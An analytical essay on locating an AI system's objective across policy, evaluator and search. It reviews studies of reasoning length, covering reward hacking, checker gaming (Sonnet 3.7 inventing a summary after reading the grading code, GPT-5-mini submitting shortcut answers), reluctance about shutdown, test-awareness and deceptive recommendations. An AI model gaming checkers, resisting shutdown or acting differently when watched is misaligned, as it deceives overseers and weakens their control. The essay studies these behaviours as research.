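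Whether raising n changes the system depends on what counts as part of the system. If users choose n with each request, it seems more like a condition of use than a part of the system. People could also disagree about whether a reward model is part of the system or an external test that the policy and search procedure have to pass.

No prediction about the three-answer system depends on where we locate its objective, because anyone who knows the policy's probabilities, the evaluator's ranking and n can calculate all the figures above. When the parts are unknown, though, "the objective lies in the evaluator" can work as a prediction about which changes would redirect the outputs. One formal account of agency relies on predictions of this kind.

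### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that the compression test in *Agents and Devices* may wrongly count the rock as an agent, since the test considers only what a system actually does.

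Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the intended side with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70

and if it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30.

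An ordinary causal model of this situation has three variables: the direction the mouse chooses, its new position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism is p for the position, q for the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule for the direction.

A mechanism intervention changes one of these in a way the mouse can learn about, for example by keeping the change in place over many trials. If experimenters lower q from 0.9 to 0.1, going left succeeds 70% of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch. It will also switch if they keep q at 0.9 and make the floor so slippery that p falls to 0.25. If they make both changes, going right is best again. Moving the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has settled on a rule, would not test whether it adapts, because it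 would have no chance to learn about the change.

The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese's location, but it wants only the cheese. Experimenters can show this by making the cheese equally likely to be on either side. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its own position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so the mouse can't be responding to the cheese's location for the sake of something else. Kenton and colleagues' procedure therefore labels the mouse's direction a decision and getting the cheese its utility. They prove that the procedure gives the right labels under several assumptions, including that agents always choose the best option and can respond to every change the experimenters make.

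MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, suggest defining a system's goal by the mechanism interventions it adapts to. For example, a language model that adjusts its answers to each user's political leanings might have the goal of pleasing the user.

### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. If someone replaced its heater with a cooling device, the thermostat would still switch the device on when the room was cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

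They treat reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, in the same way. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, but a policy with frozen weights generally behaves as before. They think a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system.

This fits the design-intent account, which also refers to the makers. But it has the awkward consequence that a fixed-weight system running on its own may have no objective, because the agent is the system plus its developers and its training. The dispute over which part contains the objective would then be about the parts of a tool, not of an agent.

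Language models are a partial exception, because a prompt can include information about a change. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds a graded notion of agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition. It excludes thermostats but allows language models some agency, since they can adapt to the context of a conversation while their weights stay the same. The frozen model that Arghal and colleagues tested on grids adapted in this way. Its prompt explained what keys and doors were for, and the model collected the key far more often when a locked door made the key useful.

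### Adaptation through search

Search also lets a system with frozen weights adapt, if the evaluator measures consequences as they happen. Suppose a policy writes programs that call a certain library function 90% of the time and programs that avoid it 10% of the time. Both kinds work until an update breaks the function. The policy has no information about the update, so a single draw then works only 10% of the time. If best-of-n runs every program and keeps one that works, it succeeds 65% of the time at n = 10 and 99.5% at n = 50. The composite system passes Kenton and colleagues' test even though its policy alone fails it, and it adapts more fully as n grows.

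MacDermott and colleagues describe adaptation as happening at different speeds. Someone who feels cold can dress more warmly at once, whereas a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. In these terms, retraining a policy is slow adaptation and searching with a live evaluator is fast.

A reward model that judged programs by reading them, and had finished training before the update, would keep giving broken programs high scores. The evaluator in the three-answer example also has fixed scores, so if the sound answers went out of date, the system would keep returning the same answers in the same proportions.

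The three-answer system could still pass the test if the evaluator is treated as part of the world. Replacing the evaluator is then a mechanism intervention, and the outputs respond to it whenever n, the number of draws, is at least 2. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would then label the score as the system's utility, but it would find no agent at n = 1. Even when n is at least 2, a system with few draws violates their assumption that agents always choose the best option.

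### One agent or two

In actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward of each one. The actor resembles a policy and the critic an evaluator, except that both keep adjusting. Kenton and colleagues model a single decision, with these utilities:

- actor: Q(a)
- critic: −(r − Q(a))²

Here a is the chosen action, r is the reward it leads to, and Q(a) is the critic's prediction of that reward. The actor is judged by how high Q(a) is, and the critic by how close Q(a) is to r.

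Suppose experimenters swap the rewards of two actions but hold the critic's predictions fixed. The actor will keep choosing the same action, because the predictions haven't changed. If the experimenters let the critic adjust, the predictions will swap and the actor will follow them. The detailed model therefore contains two agents with different utilities, and neither is maximizing reward.

Leaving out the critic gives a coarser model, in which a single agent chooses actions to maximize reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate, but they reject a third, which treats the critic as the only agent, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

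Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for the coarser model, and they supply one. They call a coarse model a valid abstraction if interventions on the detailed system have the same effects when translated into the coarse model's terms. They prove that the single-agent model is a valid abstraction and that its agent maximizes reward. This result is an exact counterpart, in a very simple system, to Shah's remark that a company can be trying to make money even if most of its staff aren't.

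Another of their theorems makes it harder to find an agent in a frozen system. If several parts follow fixed rules whatever changes elsewhere, merging them into one can't produce an agent except in a trivial sense, provided the coarse model preserves the information on which the merged part acts. An agent indifferent to every outcome is trivial in this sense, because any behaviour is optimal for it, so attributing this utility to it predicts nothing. A frozen policy, a frozen reward model and a fixed selection rule seem to meet the theorem's condition, but an evaluator that runs programs does not, because its results change when the library changes.

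Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, voting on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this method's prediction error was 89% lower when the median vote decided, but 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided. How well a single goal describes a group can therefore depend on the rule that combines its members' choices. In a composite system the search procedure supplies that rule, so a single goal could describe one system better than another with the same policy and evaluator.

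### Choosing what to put in the model

The number of agents in the actor-critic system depends on whether the model includes the critic. Kenton and colleagues give another example with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. If the model has all three, their procedure labels the blueprint a decision and the reading's correctness its utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, or the utility if it omits the reading's correctness. These labels don't conflict, because each model covers a different part of the same process.

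In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every attribution of agency depends on four choices: where the system's boundary lies, which variables determine the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has a goal if doing so counts as one.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Kenton and colleagues advise including only variables that experimenters know how to measure and change. People who agree on such variables should get the same results from the same experiment. They may also have good reasons for their choice. For example, a developer who plans to replace the evaluator next month should model it separately, while a customer who can't change it may not need to.

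Sometimes moving the boundary between agent and environment changes the description of a system but not its behaviour. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to play video games from shrunken images. The shrinking step can count as part of the player or part of the game. In a simpler example, two situations are equally common, one pays 1 and the other pays 0, and a learner that can't tell them apart predicts 0.5 for both. Both predictions are wrong if this limitation is treated as part of the learner. If it is treated as part of the environment, there is only one situation, which pays 0.5 on average, so the prediction is exactly right.

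The learner does the same thing in either case. Similarly, one can describe the six-draw system as often failing to find the top-scoring answer or as succeeding at a more limited search, and the choice of description doesn't change its outputs.

### Facts, and the use of a word

The table below lists five interventions on the original three-answer system. The second column gives each intervention's effect on the system's outputs, and each later column gives the verdict of people who place the objective in a particular part of the system. The last column assumes that n is part of the objective.

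| Intervention | Effect on outputs | Evaluator view | Policy view | Search procedure view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score fakes 0, at n = 1000 | From nearly all fake to nearly all sound | New goal | Same goal | New goal |
| Make the policy write sound answers in place of fakes, at n = 1000 | From nearly all fake to nearly all sound | Same goal | New goal | New goal |
| Raise n from 6 to 1000 | From 93% sound to nearly all fake | Same goal | Same goal | New goal |
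| Add a fake to the candidates, at n = 6 | From 93% sound to all fake | Same goal | Same goal | Same goal |
| Reverse every score, at n = 1 | None | New goal | Same goal | Same goal |

On all three views, a change in outputs is not the same as a change of goal. Adding a fake to the candidates changes nearly every output, but on all three views the goal stays the same. Reversing the scores at n = 1 changes no output, but on the evaluator view it gives the system a new goal. Someone who defines the objective by the makers' intentions would say the goal stays the same in every case.

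Disagreements about the second column are factual, and so are many others that seem to be about objectives. Experiments can show whether a policy would detect and correct a fake while writing, whether an evaluator's scores respond to the consequences of an answer, and at what budget fakes overtake sound answers. They can also show whether treating the whole system as a single agent predicts its response to an untried intervention.

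The verdicts in the other columns differ in that they depend on what "objective" means. Suppose two engineers have the weights, the code and the results of every intervention, and still disagree about whether raising n from 6 to 1000 gave the system a new goal. One uses "objective" for what the system would favour with unlimited search, and the other for what it favours at the search budget in use. No experiment could settle their disagreement, and they would lose nothing by using two different words. The same is true of a disagreement about the two repairs once both engineers know how each repaired system behaves with a planted fake and with a single draw.

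How people use the word "objective" can still have practical effects if a rule depends on it. Suppose a company's safety rules require new tests whenever a system's objective changes. On both the evaluator view and the policy view, engineers could raise n from 6 to 1000 without new tests, even though the share of fakes would rise from 6% to nearly 100%. A rule that required tests after any change to the evaluator, the policy, the selection rule or the budget would cover this change, wherever the engineers thought the objective was.

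## When one set of weights proposes, judges and searches

A rule that requires new tests after any change to the evaluator, the selection rule or the budget works only if engineers can tell these parts apart. They can't do this in a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out its working, called a trace, before it answers. In the trace, the model may propose an approach, find a fault in it, try another and decide that it has done enough. The same weights produce every word, and no separate component outputs a score that engineers could correct or reverse.

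Best-of-n also draws its candidates independently, so the first six are the same whether the system stops there or goes on to a thousand. In a reasoning trace, each sentence depends on the ones before it, so the formula Aⁿ − Bⁿ has no counterpart, and testers have to measure what a model does at each length of reasoning.

### Substitutes for the missing parts

Some of the earlier tests still apply. Engineers can change the situation described in the prompt and see whether the model adapts. They can also read and edit activations, although Arghal and colleagues found that the contents shift as a model reasons. But they can't replace the evaluator separately, because further training would also change the weights that write the proposals, and an instruction not to exploit a test changes the request rather than the evaluator.

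Limiting the length of the reasoning trace takes the place of reducing n. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means risking a loss, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's work when a raise is at stake. They cut the trace off after each sentence and made the model choose immediately, which shows where its choice changed.

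When the same weights propose, judge and search, an experimenter can edit the model's reasoning trace instead of planting a fake candidate. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies choices in which models put protecting a particular subject ahead of comparing the physical consequences. Adding reasoning that favoured protection made models more likely to choose it. But several models chose protection less often when given more thinking effort, so the effect of inserting one passage doesn't predict the effect of letting a model write more.

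Both substitutes are imperfect. Stopping best-of-n after six draws gives exactly the system that was set to draw six, but cutting off a reasoning trace halfway doesn't give the trace a model writes when told to be brief. Yuan and colleagues found that asking a model to reason could change its choice before it had written any reasoning.

The text of a trace can also mislead. Yuan and colleagues removed the endings from traces and asked another model to predict the recommendation. It was right for about 97% of the traces that led to honest recommendations and 53% of those that led to deceptive ones. Nearly half of the deceptive recommendations therefore followed reasoning that seemed to lead to an honest one.

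### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If nobody can read a model's ranking of outcomes from a separate evaluator, testers can at least check whether its errors point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually apply this formula to models they train repeatedly. Hägele and colleagues instead kept one model fixed and asked it the same question many times. Bias measures how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error.

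Error-incoherence is simplest to work out by hand with the Brier score, which represents an answer as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an error of 2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that picks the correct option 90% of the time and one particular wrong option otherwise has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.18, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The second model has a high value even though it always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, so a high value doesn't mean that the wrong answers differ from each other.

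For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly measured bias and variance with KL divergence. Bias is the divergence of the model's average prediction from the correct answer, and variance is the average divergence between the individual predictions and that average. They prompted commercial models to give a probability for each option, so that the answers could reflect uncertainty instead of being guesses.

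They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench, where they recorded which software tests each attempt passed. They also asked questions about AI safety, such as how a model feels about being unplugged. The open-ended versions of these questions have no correct answer, so they converted the responses into vectors and measured only how much the vectors varied.

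On all these tasks, errors were less consistent where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning often reflects a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting each question's samples at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, though the two halves were about equally accurate.

### Longer traces and larger budgets

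Increasing the reasoning budget had the opposite effect. It improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The two findings are compatible because the tester sets the budget, while the length of a trace depends partly on how the reasoning went. Longer traces can therefore be more incoherent without the extra reasoning being the cause.

Suppose a model gets lost in 40% of its attempts with a small budget and 20% with a large one. The lost attempts are long and reach different answers, while the others are short and reach the same answer. At either budget, the long attempts are less consistent than the short ones, but answers are more consistent overall with the larger budget because fewer attempts get lost. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets probably help by giving models more chance to backtrack and correct errors, but they did not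 establish the mechanism.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the result of the comparison within questions. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the options than a short one can. The result would then reflect a property of the questions and reveal little about the models.

Ensembling, or combining several answers to one question, also made errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the group size, and bias stayed the same. In the Brier example, averaging nine answers would reduce the variance from 0.18 to 0.02, which equals the squared bias, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

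Ensembling puts a search procedure back around the reasoning model, and some of these procedures make errors more consistent and more frequent. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 60% of attempts and the correct answer in the other 40%, a system that returns the most common of 101 answers will be wrong about 98% of the time.

### What a consistent error can show

A capable system with a fixed wrong goal should make consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues argued this in a reply to *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critical post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that a schemer would reliably achieve a specific outcome that its developers did not want.

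There are exceptions. One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is random, so a perfect player would look inconsistent. RobertM added that a deceptive system might behave well while anyone was measuring it. The three-answer system is another exception. With the sound answer as the target, its error-incoherence is 0.50 at n = 1, 0.94 at n = 6, 0.37 at n = 100 and almost 0 at n = 1000. Its evaluator ranks fakes first at every n, but its errors become consistent only when the search finds fakes reliably.

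Bias alone doesn't prove a wrong goal either, since a broken model that gives every question the same answer is also perfectly consistent. In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably. RobertM objected that the smaller networks' bias came from lack of ability, not from a tendency to aim elsewhere. This seems right, because a network too weak to follow the path will stop short of the lowest point whatever it has learned to aim for.

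Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, so their results are weak evidence about reward hacking, which arises when that gap is large. They expect the second gap to dominate the errors of very capable models trained on badly specified objectives.

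### Three readings of a shift

When a model's answers change with the length of its reasoning, the model may have acquired a new goal, it may be pursuing the same goal more effectively, or its answers may have become noisier. Tests that keep the weights fixed should give different results under each explanation.

| Test | Changed goal | Same goal, better pursued | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one question many times with long reasoning | Answers agree on a new outcome | Answers agree on an outcome that serves the old goal | Answers scatter |
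| Take the most common answer after long reasoning | Differs from the usual short-reasoning answer | May differ from it | Usually matches it |
| Describe the new outcome in the prompt but keep the reasoning short | Model passes it up | Model chooses it | No reliable effect |

The experiment in the last row resembles planting a fake among the candidates. If a model exploits a faulty test as soon as someone describes the fault, it had held back only because it couldn't find the fault itself. If it declines to exploit the fault after brief reasoning but does exploit it after long reasoning, better search can't explain the difference, because the model was told about the fault both times.

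A changed belief could still explain the shift, since Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs vary from one passage of reasoning to the next. If so, correcting the belief should reverse the shift.

### Longer reasoning, worse answers

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning often made results worse. In one, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statistics, and asks how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning lengthened. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only when they let it choose how long to reason and ranked its answers by length. Confusion can itself lengthen reasoning, so Opus 4's decline, which also appeared when they assigned reasoning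 budgets, is better evidence that longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included examples of other students with their grades, the model went back to relying mainly on study hours at every reasoning budget. The changed-belief reading explains this well, since the examples corrected the error by giving the model information about the world, and nothing in the prompt gave it a different aim.

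More reasoning can also leave a consistent error untouched. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models for six biases known from human psychology, using 30 decision problems and 12,350 calls. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Each problem had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias, and the score was

s = k × (mean answer to the biased version − mean answer to the neutral version) / (number of options − 1)

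where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction.

Anchoring appeared in every model, with an average score of 0.163, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any of them. Keeping estimates close to irrelevant numbers is not a plausible goal, so anchoring is a clear case of a consistent error that doesn't reflect an objective. Framing effects, in which describing a choice as a gain or a loss changes the decision, ran in the opposite direction from those in humans.

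Kraishan also recorded how much each model reasoned. At requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens, while GPT-5.1 averaged between 116 and 118. DeepSeek R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls. The study therefore covers a narrow range of reasoning lengths. An experimenter who recorded only the requested limits could wrongly conclude that reasoning has no effect, when the amount of reasoning had barely changed.

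### Self-preservation and honesty

Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they minded being shut down. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. o3's share rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed between 71% and 72%. When Sonnet 4 reasoned at length, it often expressed reluctance to stop existing, though it also questioned whether the feeling was real.

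The fall in Sonnet 4's percentages could reflect noise rather than a new goal of survival. If most of the questions have two options, like the one Gema and colleagues quote, more random answers should move the percentages towards 50%. A model that had come to value its survival should fall well below 50% and give the same answer each time. Hägele and colleagues repeated a question about disconnection and found that Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample. They chose this question because its answers varied unusually widely, so it doesn't show how the model answers the rest.

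*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite trend. In gpt-oss-20b, self-preservation bias fell steadily as the compute budget rose, and removing the reasoning from a small Qwen model raised its rate of biased answers from 41.6% to 85.6%. But longer reasoning sometimes led models to recognize the dilemma as a test, and reasoning models showed much less bias when the prompt contained signs of an evaluation. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models recognizing that they are being tested.

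Yuan and colleagues found that longer reasoning generally made models more honest. Their explanation is that honest answers are more stable: rewording a dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding random noise to the activations changed many deceptive choices to honest ones, but seldom the reverse. If so, random disturbances during a long trace will tend to leave the model with an honest answer, even if the trace contains no convincing argument for honesty. Noise can then shift answers consistently in one direction, so agreement among the final answers doesn't rule out noise as the cause.

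### Reasoning effort and reward hacking

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured how often models took unintended actions that would score well. In one of its eight settings, a model has to summarize several articles but finds that one file is empty, and the grading code checks only the format of its answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the code and then invented a summary.

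They suggested that more reasoning could either reduce or increase exploitation. If exploits are impulsive, it should lead a model to reconsider, but if they are deliberate, it should help the model find and carry them out. All six models with adjustable effort exploited more at high effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models exploited as much or more with no reasoning. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced exploitation. When the task was to record sales and meet a quota, the Claude models logged invalid sales less often with more reasoning, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often, so neither explanation fits every model.

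Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a stronger effect on logic puzzles. Models had to infer a general rule, such as that trains with a red car go east, but a checker that tests only the given trains will also accept a list of the eastbound ones. To detect such lists, they renamed the trains and checked whether the model's answer still worked, as a real rule would. GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

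Noise is an unlikely explanation because random mistakes would seldom satisfy the checker. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker that determined their rewards. The copy trained with the faulty checker increasingly used shortcuts, while the other hardly used them. This supports the view that more reasoning serves an aim that training has already put in the weights, though GPT-5-mini's training may have differed.

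Noam Brown similarly argues in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* that greater capability in agents trained with more compute amplifies reward hacking without making it a fundamentally different problem. Task length may matter separately from reasoning length. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) varied the number of linked steps in a task and found that exploitation generally rose as the number of steps increased, more steeply in models trained mainly by reinforcement learning for reasoning.

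None of these results requires a changed goal, but a reasoning model could acquire one more easily than best-of-n could. A sentence early in a reasoning trace can affect everything after it, while nothing carries over between best-of-n draws. If a model writes that protecting one person matters most and then acts on that, the sentence works like a goal for the rest of the attempt. Testers can check its influence by deleting it and letting the model continue from there. If the model's choice reverses, the sentence guided this attempt, but the tendency to write it was already in the weights.
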